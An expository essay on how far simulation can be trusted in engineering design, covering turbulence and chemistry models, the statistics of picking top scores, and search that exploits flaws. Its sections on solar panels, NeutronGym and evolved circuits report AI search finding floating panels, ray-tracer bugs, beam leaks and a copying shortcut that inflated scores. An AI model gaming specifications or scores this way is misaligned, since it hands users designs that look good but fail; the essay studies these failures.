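Molecular dynamics is limited by how long a simulation takes to run. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. Each step has to be much shorter than the fastest vibration of a chemical bond, so a typical step covers 2 femtoseconds (2×10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulating one millisecond of molecular motion therefore takes 5×10¹¹ steps. If the computer needs a millisecond for each step, the run lasts about 16 years. The atoms can be divided among more processors, but the steps have to run in order because each one starts from the result of the one before.

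A thousand times more computing power would let direct simulation reach Reynolds numbers ten times higher and let CCSD(T) handle molecules only 2.7 times larger. Going from a molecule of 20 atoms to a protein of 2,000 with CCSD(T) would take 10¹⁴ times the computation. Better hardware alone will not provide an increase that large, although a better algorithm could make the computation grow more slowly with molecule size.

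### Why averages are easier to predict than paths

Turbulent air and jostling molecules are chaotic, which means a small error in the starting state grows exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ depends on the system. If the error doubles every second, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. So nobody will predict where each eddy behind a car will be several minutes later.

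A car designer can use the average drag without knowing where each eddy is. Two simulations that start from slightly different states soon produce different eddies, but both keep passing through the same range of patterns, so they give the same average drag. For the same reason, climate scientists can predict that July will be warmer than January without forecasting the weather on any particular day. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of independent samples, so halving it takes a run four times as long. Uzun and Malik typically averaged over 30 times as long as air takes to pass the hump.

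Averages don't answer every design question. A wind turbine may fail in the worst gust in 20 years, which a simulation of one ordinary hour probably won't contain. Some systems also have more than one long-run pattern. When a wing is close to stalling, the air over it can stay attached or break away, and a small disturbance may determine which.

### Errors in affordable turbulence models

Most engineers use Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) models, which calculate only the average flow and represent the effect of the eddies with fitted formulas. Large-eddy simulation (LES) calculates the large eddies and approximates the small ones. Wall-modelled LES also approximates the thin layer of air next to the surface, where the eddies are tiny. Yang and Griffin estimated how the computation required by the eddy-resolving methods grows, and *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering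 turbulence problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) does the same for RANS.

| Method | What it calculates directly | How cost grows | Cost after a thousandfold rise in Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | All eddies | Re^2.91 | About 540 million times |
| Wall-resolved LES | Large eddies, including those near the surface | Re^2.72 | About 145 million times |
| Wall-modelled LES | Large eddies away from the surface | Re^1.14 | About 2,600 times |
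| RANS | Average flow only | log(Re) | About 1.6 times, going from 10⁵ to 10⁸ |

RANS takes little computing power, but it is unreliable for some flows because, according to Li and colleagues, no universal rule gives the effect of the eddies from the average flow. Its fitted formulas work well while air follows a surface and badly where the air separates from it, as happens behind a stalled wing. *Spectral analysis of attached and separated turbulent flows over a Gaussian-shaped bump* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of RANS simulations with an experiment. The simulations generally matched the pressure outside the separated region, but all of them got it wrong inside.

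On the NASA hump, RANS overestimates the length of the separated region by about 35%. Uzun and Malik did much better with wall-resolved LES. In the experiment, air rejoins the wall 1.11 hump lengths from the front of the hump. Their first simulation, which covered a narrow slice of the flow with about 210 million grid points, gave 1.095. A slice twice as wide should have been more realistic, but it gave about 1.06. With 850 million points, the wide simulation gave 1.091. They concluded that the narrow slice's good result may have been luck.

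A designer can often tolerate an error that affects every candidate equally. *Physics-guided surrogate learning enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings* (2026) compares RANS with detailed LES for a wing, with and without suction through its surface. RANS underestimated total drag by about 10% in both cases, but it correctly predicted whether suction would raise or lower the lift and each part of the drag.

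Errors do not always cancel this well. *DrivAerRim* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared four RANS models with wind-tunnel measurements of a car. Closing the openings in the wheel rims lowered the measured drag coefficient by about 0.006. Two models came close to that figure, while the others predicted reductions of 0.014 and 0.022. Fitting deflectors in front of the wheels lowered the measured coefficient by 0.007, and the models predicted reductions between 0.010 and 0.014. One of the two models that were close for the rims had the largest error for the deflectors. All four models correctly predicted that both changes would reduce drag.

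Xia and colleagues then used the most consistent model to simulate 904 rim designs, each taking about 1,440 processor-core-hours. The drag coefficients ran from 0.2334 to 0.2551, a spread of about 0.022. The model had been wrong by 0.003 on the deflectors. If its errors for the rims are similar, it can separate good rims from bad ones but cannot reliably rank the best few, which may differ by only a few thousandths. The researchers chose the model because it did well on these wind-tunnel tests, so they have no independent measure of its accuracy on a new change to the car.

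### Verification and validation

Engineers use verification to test whether the computer solved the equations correctly, and validation to test whether the results match reality. *2D NASA Wall-Mounted Hump Separated Flow Validation Case*, a page on NASA's Turbulence Modeling Resource website, makes the same distinction between implementing a model correctly and reproducing the physics.

A common way to check a numerical solution is to refine the grid until the answer stops changing. When Xia and colleagues went from 98 million to 180 million cells, the car's drag coefficient changed by 0.002, and much of that change should cancel when they compare two rims on similar grids. The four turbulence models' predictions for the effect of closing the rims differed by 0.016. Wind tunnel measurements settled that difference, which a finer grid would not have done.

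Sometimes a simulation is inaccurate because its grid is too coarse. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) reports wall-modelled large-eddy simulations of an aircraft in its high-lift configuration, which is used for take-off and landing. Refining the grid from about 100 million cells to 300–500 million brought the predicted stall closer to wind-tunnel results and improved the drag prediction. The predicted lift hardly changed, so someone who checked only the lift would have thought the coarse grid was good enough.

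In quantum chemistry, too, extra computation can keep reducing numerical error long after predictions stop becoming more realistic. *Scaling Density Functional Theory with Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes this for molecules of 7 to 74 atoms. More detailed calculations kept approaching the exact solution of an approximate theory, but beyond a certain point they got no closer to the behaviour of real electrons, because the remaining error came from the theory's approximations.

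An invention agent can verify a simulation by itself, because verification needs only computing time. Validation requires a real-world measurement. If a company already has one from a similar product, the agent doesn't need a new experiment, but the old measurement is weaker evidence the more the new design differs from that product.

### Density functional theory

The approximate theory in that example is density functional theory (DFT), the standard way to calculate the properties of molecules and materials. It replaces the full description of every electron with the density of electrons at each point in space. DFT is exact in principle, but one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the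 computation required grows as N³ for the simpler functionals and N⁴ for the "hybrid" functionals that are usually more accurate, where N is the number of electrons. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore multiplies the computation by 8 or 16, compared with 128 for CCSD(T).

Chemists aim for errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) because reaction rates are very sensitive to energy. A rate varies as e^(−E/RT), where E is the reaction's energy barrier and RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 2.8 kcal/mol changes it more than a hundredfold.

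Skala, a functional that Luise and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, has an average error of 2.8 kcal/mol on a standard set of chemical problems. It is a neural network trained on about 400,000 accurate energy differences. It is more accurate than the best hybrids on that set, yet the computation it needs grows with the size of the system only as fast as a simpler functional's. The average is weighted across many kinds of energy, so the error for any one reaction may be much smaller or larger. According to Luise and colleagues, current functionals are not accurate enough, so computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

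It is also hard to know in advance which functional to trust. *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)* (Liang and Head-Gordon, 2025) tested 29 functionals against 8,377 reference values. Functionals that predicted reaction energies well did not reliably predict vibration frequencies or the effects of electric fields. The most elaborate class of functionals had an average error about 25% lower than the best hybrids but needed careful handling.

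Some metal compounds that can switch between two magnetic states with nearly the same energy are especially difficult to simulate. *How Accurately Can We Describe Spin Crossover?* (2026) reports that commonly used functionals missed the energy difference by more than 15 kilojoules per mole (3.6 kcal/mol), an error of nearly 100%. With an error that large, a calculation may not show which state is more stable. Large errors can also occur in familiar chemistry. According to *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials*, a CCSD(T) check of more than 10,000 reaction barriers found unexpectedly large errors in a functional that is normally reliable.

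### Force fields and surrogates on unfamiliar cases

DFT is still far too slow for most molecular dynamics, so researchers use force fields, formulas that give the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours. Classical force fields treat chemical bonds as springs, and most cannot represent a reaction because the user fixes the list of bonds at the start. Machine-learned force fields avoid that restriction by training on many DFT calculations. Like other surrogate models, they add their own errors to those of DFT.

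On familiar types of material, the added error can be small. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) tested 14 machine-learned force fields on about 1.45 million ordered crystals, mostly alloys, from a DFT database that none of them had trained on. Their average errors in formation energy ranged from 18 to 127 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. DFT databases also differ from one another on the same crystals, typically by 6 to 8 meV. The average difference is higher, at 16 to 30 meV, because a few crystals differ enormously. The best force field therefore matched the database about as closely as another set of DFT calculations would have.

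The two best force fields may have trained on some of the test crystals, because about 450,000 crystals in the database also appear in another one called Alexandria, and both had trained on part of Alexandria. Hart and Pursley compared the force fields with DFT, not with real alloys. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) describes similar evidence for vibrations. In a comparison on about 10,000 semiconductors, the errors of one machine-learned force field were smaller than the difference between two common DFT functionals.

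In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) trained models on small organic molecules, then tested them separately on new arrangements of the same molecules and on different molecules built from the same parts. Models trained on carbon chains of 2 to 6 atoms mostly performed well on chains of 7 to 13.

Predictions were much harder for molecules that combine familiar chemical groups. A carboxylic acid contains an oxygen–hydrogen group like the one in alcohols and a carbon–oxygen double bond like the one in aldehydes, but models trained on alcohols and aldehydes failed on the acids. MACE, the best of the models trained from scratch, had force errors more than ten times as large as on familiar molecules and energy errors more than a hundred times as large. When a molecule had two acid groups instead of one,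 MACE's energy errors rose about a thousandfold.

These ratios look large partly because the errors on familiar molecules were tiny. But in one of the acids, the errors on the worst atoms were almost as large as the forces themselves, which would ruin a simulation of that part of the molecule. Models that had first trained on millions of other molecules were not consistently better after fine-tuning, and adding more training examples didn't close the gap for the acids. An acid group isn't simply the sum of its two parts, so a model that has learned only the parts can't be trusted with a new combination. The benchmark covers small molecules in a vacuum, so the figures may not apply to metals or proteins.

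Surrogates for turbulence have a similar record. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to correct a RANS model for flow over a row of hills at a Reynolds number of 5,600, then used it at Reynolds numbers up to 37,000. One version was constrained to follow the "law of the wall", a well-established pattern of velocities near a surface, and its error stayed nearly constant. An unconstrained version did about as well on the training flow, but at higher Reynolds numbers it predicted a separated region that was far too short. The shape of the hills never changed, so the test doesn't show how well either version would work on new shapes.

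Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, offers a general explanation for such failures, arguing that current AI systems interpolate well within their training data but extrapolate poorly beyond it, and that simulators have biases of their own. The longer carbon chains and the constrained turbulence model are partial exceptions. In both, the new case differed from the training data in one regular way, such as more copies of the same unit or a thinner layer at the wall.

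A surrogate is easier to work with if it fails harmlessly or gives a warning. *Towards a Generalized SA Model* (2025) describes a turbulence correction that had almost no effect on types of flow missing from its training data, so the user got nearly the original model's answer. Warnings are less dependable. In *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026), a correction applied to the NASA hump generally improved on the original model, but its error bands were too narrow to cover the remaining error. Overly narrow error bands are a serious problem for an invention agent, because searching for high scores tends to lead it towards unfamiliar designs.

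Training a surrogate also requires running simulations first. The 904 car simulations by Xia and colleagues took about 1.3 million core-hours. A surrogate trained on all of them saves computation only if an agent then evaluates many more than 904 rims.

### Five cases, from most to least predictable

For an ordinary elastic part, such as a metal bracket, the equations are reliable, handbooks give the stiffness of common metals to within a few per cent, and a finite-element simulation may take only minutes. The largest error in predicting how far the part will bend often comes from the bolts and the wall that hold the bracket, as in the example of the aluminium tube. Predicting when the bracket will crack after years of vibration is much harder, because that depends on its flaws and its actual loads.

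An antenna is about as predictable, and for some purposes more so, because Maxwell's equations are practically exact at this scale and the materials are simple. Errors come mainly from manufacturing and the surroundings. At 28 gigahertz, a frequency that some mobile networks use, the wavelength is only about 11 mm. Making a resonant element 1% too long lowers its frequency by about 1%, which could shift a narrow-band antenna partly outside its intended band. A plastic case or the user's hand can also shift the frequency. Engineers can simulate both if they know the case material and where people will hold the device.

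A combustion chamber is considerably harder to simulate. Physicists know the equations of flow and heat, but the fuel burns through hundreds of reactions whose rates are only partly known, and the turbulence takes too much computation to calculate in full. Simulations can compare average temperatures and pressures for different shapes. They are less reliable at predicting soot, or whether the flame will go out or start to pulsate, because these can depend on small differences between large effects, so developers still need to fire the chamber on a test stand.

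Simulation predicts some properties of a new alloy better than others. DFT can estimate the stiffness of a perfect crystal, or whether the crystal is likely to be stable, well enough to discard many bad candidates. Strength and corrosion resistance depend on grains, impurities and how a factory heats and cools the metal. A cubic millimetre of aluminium contains about 6×10¹⁹ atoms, whereas DFT calculations usually handle hundreds or a few thousand. Engineers bridge that gap with formulas fitted to test data, which don't exist for a truly new alloy. For this reason, a new alloy ranks below the combustion chamber, even though its simplest properties are easier to calculate than a flame.

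A living cell comes last because it falls short on all three questions. Biologists have no complete set of equations for it at a scale that a computer could use, and they have not measured most of the reaction rates of its thousands of kinds of molecules. Simulating every atom from the laws of physics would take too much computation, since even a millisecond takes 5×10¹¹ steps and a cell may take hours or days to respond to a drug.

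## How search exploits errors in specifications and simulators

An agent that simulates thousands of designs and keeps the one with the best score tends to pick a design that the simulator overrates, such as a lattice bracket with dozens of welds that the simulator treats as perfect. Gaps in the specification cause a similar problem, because a design can also score well by doing something that nobody thought to forbid.

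### Why specifications leave things out

People usually write specifications for other people, who fill in the gaps without noticing them. A customer who orders a solar structure for a flat roof doesn't write that every panel needs a support, because no engineer would leave one hanging in mid-air. An automatic search keeps the design that scores best within the stated limits, so a requirement that affects neither the score nor the limits has no influence on the result. An LLM may well include supports without being told to, but if it proposes hundreds of structures and a program picks the winner by energy alone, a single design with an unsupported panel can win.

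Writing a longer list of requirements helps only up to a point, because most requirements describe failures that somebody has already seen or imagined, and a new kind of design can fail in a new way. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, including many where a system met a badly stated goal as written but not as intended. They argue that large models trained on internet text have not solved this problem and can make it worse. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures happen.

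Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) argue in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* that research often starts with a vague aim and that the criteria for success shift as understanding grows. They had LLM agents search for programs that solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The aim was to solve large puzzles quickly, but testing every program on them would have taken too much computing, so the agents wrote 42 scoring rules. Early rules extrapolated from small puzzles, and later ones rewarded the largest size that a program had solved.

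With the same search method, results depended heavily on the choice of rule. Some fixed rules never got past the starting size of 453 variables, while a fixed expert rule reached 2,560. A repeat run with that expert rule stopped at 640, so luck mattered too. The version whose rules kept changing reached 1,280.

Customers for physical products often find out what they want by looking at a first version. An agent that returns a design in a day lets them find a missing requirement sooner, much as the experts using AlphaEvolve learned from its results what they had left out. Fast design makes an incomplete specification easier to fix if the omission shows in a drawing or simulation.

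Some specifications are nearly complete because engineers have been adding to them for a century. In 1905 a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and about ten years later the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code. Modern pressure vessel codes cover materials, wall thickness, welds, inspection and a pressure test before use. An agent designing an ordinary tank could take most of its safety requirements from such a code. The floating wind foundation in the study by Yu and colleagues benefited from similar rules.

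A design code is most reliable for designs like those its writers knew. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had checked it against steady wind pressure. Its deck was unusually narrow and shallow, and in November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 65 km/h twisted it until it collapsed. An agent that looks for unusual designs because they score well is more likely to produce one that the code doesn't cover.

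### The cost of picking the best score

A simple model shows how much of a winning score is likely to be error. Suppose an agent tests N candidates. Each has a true quality Q, and the test returns a score S = Q + E, where E is the test's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ and τ respectively.

The test's predictive validity, r, is the correlation between score and true quality. In this model r = σ/√(σ² + τ²), so r² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true quality. Among candidates with a score of s, the average true quality is therefore r²s.

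The scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), which equals σ/r. If m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the best score is (σ/r)m on average. Multiplying by r² gives the winner's expected true quality:

r² × (σ/r) × m = rσm

Suppose the errors vary as much as the true quality does, which makes r about 0.71. With 1,000 candidates, m is 3.24. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the winner's score averages 4.58, but its true quality averages only 2.29. Half of its apparent advantage is error, even though the test is right on average across all the candidates.

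| Candidates | Expected maximum, m | Winner's score (r = 0.71) | Winner's true quality | True quality if one design in 1,000 exploits a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

In the basic model, the winner's expected quality keeps rising as the search gets longer, although each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before and the gap between score and quality widens. A better test can improve the winner more than a longer search can. With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.71 to 0.90 lifts the winner's expected quality to 2.92, whereas testing 10,000 candidates at 0.71 lifts it only to 2.72. The same trade-off applies to screening drug candidates.

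Real exploits can be much worse, because a software bug can produce enormous errors that would be practically impossible under a normal distribution. The last column of the table shows what happens if one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it a score of 10, although its true quality is average. A search of ten candidates has a 1% chance of including such a design, so the bug hardly matters. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and nearly 100% with 10,000, so the larger search almost always returns a design no better than one picked at random. In this example, stopping at 100 candidates gives a better result than continuing to 10,000.

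That example assumes random sampling. A search that builds each round on the previous winners will usually find a bug sooner, because it exaggerates whatever feature benefits from the bug. A design that exploits a bug can also actually be far worse than average, since some such designs cannot be built at all.

### Solar panels in mid-air

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, May 2026) describes a search that found two such exploits. The study, from Google Research and Harvard, looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel. A flat panel does badly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, it receives only about a third of the direct sunlight that a panel facing the sun would.

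A coding agent reproduced a 2012 study that proposed three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels, including an "open cube" with panels on the floor and four walls. An LLM then wrote and revised programs that generate new shapes out of triangles. A simulator scored each shape by the total energy it would collect in a day. It moved the sun across the sky in six-minute steps and traced rays from small patches of each panel towards the sun to check whether another panel blocked the light.

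The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as the flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air so that light could pass underneath. The specification had never required the panels to be connected, so this exploit didn't depend on any error in how the simulator calculated light. The coding agent identified the problem and proposed a check that starts from the triangles touching the ground and moves to any triangle that shares a corner with one already reached. If the check can't reach every triangle, the design gets a heavy penalty.

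The next search exploited the simulator itself. It produced slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of each other. The ray tracer has limited numerical precision, and at such small gaps it failed to register some of the panels. Simulated light therefore passed through solid material, and several panels collected the same sunlight. The researchers added penalties for overlapping panels and blocked designs that reached outside the permitted space to escape shadows.

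After each search, the coding agent and a human expert checked the winning designs for violations of physics, the agent patched the simulator or the scoring, and the search ran again. The simulator was adapted from the code behind the 2012 study. That study had not exposed the flaw because its human-designed shapes had no very thin gaps.

The valid designs were much less impressive. The best one with the same panel area as the open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube and 2.3 times as much as the flat panel. Another design, with 40% less panel area than the cube, collected 89% as much energy. Brenner and colleagues count both as successes, and the second could be useful where panels are expensive.

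The 2.9% gain is small enough that a remaining error could explain it. The simulation covers only direct sunlight on one midsummer day, and it ignores the electrical losses that occur when shaded and sunlit cells share a circuit. The connection check would also accept a large panel hanging by one corner, and the energy score ignores wind. An exploit worth 3% would look like an ordinary improvement, unlike the fourfold gain, which made it obvious that something was wrong.

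### Leaked beams and copied answers in NeutronGym

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) documents nine ways in which its own scoring or tasks went wrong. Ding and Do, who work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built NeutronGym to test and train LLM agents on designing instruments that use beams of neutrons to study materials. McStas, a well-established simulator, traces neutrons through each design and calculates what the detectors would record.

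One task was to maximise the signal in an instrument that measures how a sample scatters neutrons. Most neutrons go straight through the sample and hit a beamstop, while the detector counts those that change direction. Fully opening the instrument's two pinholes let the direct beam leak around the beamstop and onto the detector. With no model involved, this setting passed eight of 25 test cases, one of them at 11,992 times the target. The targets came from a conventional search that had made the same mistake, and 22 of its 35 stored best designs leaked.

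McStas simulated those neutrons correctly, because they would have reached a real detector too. The error was in the score, which counted all neutrons instead of only scattered ones. Leakage makes the pattern narrower, so an upper limit on its width couldn't catch the leak. Ding and Do therefore first required the width to stay within a range, and later added a geometric check for direct beam.

NeutronGym also uses a law of physics to check designs. Mirrors and apertures cannot make a beam more concentrated in position and direction than its source, which limits the number of neutrons a detector can receive. In the two signal-maximising tasks, NeutronGym rejects any design that exceeds this limit by more than 10%. Such a check needs no reference design and could expose many simulator bugs, but it would not have stopped the leak, because leaked neutrons also obey the law.

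McStas follows a random sample of neutrons, so its scores also contain random error. When the researchers reran the best of 30 noisy evaluations with new random numbers, it fell below its target, as expected from the selection formula. Rerunning the winner is an easy way to correct for random error, but it doesn't help with a bug, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

Scoring errors can also cause good designs to fail. An early version of NeutronGym sometimes graded the wrong detector, and three of six correct instruments failed.

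Training produced the most misleading result. On a task about guiding a beam, it raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 18.0% to 98.7%. The researchers then found that a simple rule, copying two limits from the task description into the answer, succeeded in 96.3% of cases, so the high score was almost no evidence of design ability. They now test each kind of task with fixed answers and simple rules before giving it to a model, and four of their own task designs failed these tests. On a replacement task whose targets came from a hidden design, training raised the same model's success rate from 11.3% to 76.7%, while the best fixed answer succeeded in 4.0% of cases.

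### Circuits that used their surroundings

Search can also exploit physical tests, as experiments with electronic circuits have shown. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors without the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer connected the transistors through programmable switches, measured each real circuit's output for two milliseconds and bred new circuits from the best ones. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise, to give the search something to build on.

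Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, apparently amplifying signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's tracks serving as an aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because current was flowing to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench.

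Even the successful circuits depended on their particular parts. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. Simulated versions didn't oscillate, although the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. Adrian Thompson had found a similar problem in a circuit that distinguished a high tone from a low one. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of one chip.

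These tests used real circuits, so they had no model error. But measuring one circuit in one room is a proxy for what a customer needs, since the customer's circuit must work in any room with any batch of transistors. Testing each candidate on several boards at several temperatures would have removed much of the problem, but it would have taken several times as long.

### Agents with a faulty simulator

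A more capable agent might notice that its simulator is wrong and work around the fault. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An agent receives a plate of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment and a program that simulates heat flow. It may design four more experiments. The agent must estimate how well the plate conducts heat, how much heat the plate stores and how quickly the plate loses heat to the air. For each, it gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

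In some tasks the simulator omits something that happens in the plate, such as heat crossing a glued joint, heat escaping through the edges, or conductivity rising as the plate warms. In one example with a hidden joint, the simulator's best fit looked almost perfect, but the fitted conductivity was 12% too low. The small differences between simulation and measurement followed a regular pattern, which was the clue to the error.

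Weston and colleagues tested nine models, running each three times on 93 tasks. When the simulator lacked real physics and the task offered no better simulator, seven of the models gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only 20% to 62% of the time. The figure was 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Wider ranges do not explain the difference. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, against about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5.

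Astra usually succeeded by designing experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. In one task, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature, and Astra and Opus had to estimate its value at room temperature, which was 0.70. Opus ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran experiments that heated it gently and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Even when Astra didn't identify the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value in 82% of cases, compared with 77% for Opus when it did identify the effect.

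Astra and all the current Claude models predicted a further hidden measurement within their stated range in every task with missing physics, even when the properties they reported were wrong. A correct prediction was therefore not evidence that the agent had understood the plate. Fitted values can compensate for a missing effect in the sample they came from. If an engineer used the same conductivity in a different product, it could still be wrong without that compensation.

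More reasoning helped some models. At a higher reasoning setting, Opus's ranges contained the truth 97% of the time, but it wrote about 13 times as much text as at its default setting. Qwen3.8 wrote even more than that by default, and its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time. So some models handle a faulty simulator much better than others, and the best current models handle it well, at least in this test.

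The setting is narrow. All the tasks involve heating a plate, the missing effects are well known to specialists, and the "real" plate is a more detailed simulation. The researchers have no human results for comparison. The agents also had measurements, whereas an agent designing entirely in simulation would have none to check its simulator against. It would have to suspect from general knowledge alone that the simulator omits a joint. The result is better evidence for having an invention agent run a few well-chosen experiments than for having it run none.

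### Remedies and their limits

One precaution is to score the winners again with a second simulator. Suppose the two simulators have equally large but independent errors. If the agent averages their scores, r in the worked example rises from 0.71 to 0.82, and the best of 1,000 candidates is worth 2.65 instead of 2.29. A second simulator is even more useful against bugs, because a design that scores well only because of a bug in one ray tracer will rarely score well in another with different code.

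However, simulators often share assumptions. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.8, averaging raises the winner's worth only to 2.35. The four turbulence models that Xia and colleagues compared all overestimated how much wheel deflectors reduce a car's drag, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their scoring system, which gives more weight to rules that agree with one another but can't tell whether they agree because they are accurate or because they share the same errors. A second simulator has to include different physics to be useful, as the detailed stent model that confirmed a little over half of the agent's improvement did. Such simulators are often much slower.

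An agent can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each design's score. Suppose the simulator predicts a 30% saving for one design, with an uncertainty of 15 percentage points, and a 20% saving for another, with an uncertainty of 3. If the penalty is twice the uncertainty, the first scores 0 and the second scores 14, so the agent picks the second. This makes the search less likely to favor designs for which the simulator's predictions are highly uncertain.

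The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, and a faulty simulator's output doesn't directly show what the simulator leaves out. In SciResearch-Eval, the researchers told three Claude models that their ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be wider. This changed neither the models' scores nor how often their ranges contained the true value. When the researchers instead described Astra's experimental strategy, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.5 for two of the three models, but those models' ranges also narrowed and still missed the true value about as often. Even when the estimates are good, a heavy penalty can make the search miss the best inventions, because they may be among the unfamiliar designs, which are the most uncertain.

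Engineers have long allowed for errors by leaving a margin, but a margin that suits an ordinary design may be too small for the design that scores highest in a search. In the worked example with 1,000 candidates, the winner's score is too high by an average of 2.29 standard deviations of the test's error. A margin of two standard deviations would cover about 98% of designs picked at random but fewer than half of the winners.

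Margins can also use up the improvement. The aluminium tube weighed 185 g and had a calculated bend of just under 1 mm, but the bolts and wall added about 0.2 mm. To leave room for that, the calculated bend must stay below 0.8 mm. A tube with the same outer dimensions and uniform walls would then need 5 mm walls and weigh 270 g, over the 250 g limit. A margin on bending also doesn't protect against a failure that the specification omits, such as vibration from a nearby motor.

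Physical spot checks can catch errors that every simulator shares. The agent should have workshops build designs from the top of its ranking, because tests of ordinary designs are weak evidence about the ones that a search selects. Suppose a third of the top-scoring designs are exploits with unrelated causes. Building three top-scoring designs then gives a 96% chance that at least one works. If the same bug produced all three, they will all fail, but the failures will reveal the bug, and the agent can correct the simulator and search again.

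A spot check tests a design only under particular conditions, and the design may depend on them, as the circuits that relied on a soldering iron did. Varying the temperature, the batch of material and the test equipment makes the check more reliable but requires more builds.

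## From a design that passes in simulation to a working product

A design that passes a second simulator and a few spot checks still has to become a product that a factory can make repeatedly and customers can rely on. Many products also need a regulator's approval. The last premise of the argument for simulation is that none of this will require a redesign. An engineered object usually goes through six stages, which overlap in practice. The floating wind foundation received its approval in principle before the first stage.

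| Stage | What happens | What people learn that the simulation usually left out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design | Engineers add every bolt, seal, connector and tolerance | Whether someone can assemble, inspect and repair the product |
| Prototype | A workshop builds one and measures how it runs | Errors in the simulation's inputs, and effects that parts have on one another |
| Endurance tests | The prototype runs for a long time or in harsh conditions | Wear, cracks and rare faults |
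| Manufacturing process | A factory makes the product repeatedly | How much copies vary, and how many the factory must scrap |
| Suppliers | Other companies provide materials and parts | Whether they can meet the tolerances, price and delivery dates |
| Certification | A regulator examines the evidence | Whether the evidence convinces someone outside the company |

LEAP 71, a Dubai company founded in 2023, has taken rocket engines designed by software as far as the prototype stage. Its tests are among the best public evidence of how such designs perform once built.

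### How Noyron designs a rocket engine

LEAP 71's software, Noyron, is a program into which people have written physics formulas, engineering rules and the limits of manufacturing machines. The company calls it a "Large Computational Engineering Model", but it works differently from a large language model. Josefine Lissner, an aerospace engineer and one of the company's two founders, says in *Test-firing my Noyron TKL-5 thruster* (2024) that she wrote the part that designs rocket engines herself. She drew on her own knowledge and on 120 academic journals, according to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024).

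A user gives Noyron a few requirements, such as the propellants, the thrust and the pressure in the combustion chamber. Noyron calculates the shape of the chamber, the cooling channels and the injector, and writes a file for a 3D printer. Generating a new version takes less than 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. Two weeks before its first test engine was made, LEAP 71 changed both propellants, and Noyron produced a new design to suit them.

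Noyron is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same engine. It can design only what its rules cover, and Lissner's team had to extend its physics before it could produce a new type of engine. An LLM agent, such as the one that redesigned the stent, may give a different answer each time and can propose an idea that nobody wrote into it. Noyron is therefore a specialised tool, not an invention agent, although an agent could use it or help write its rules. The later stages are much the same for designs from either kind of software.

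### The first firing

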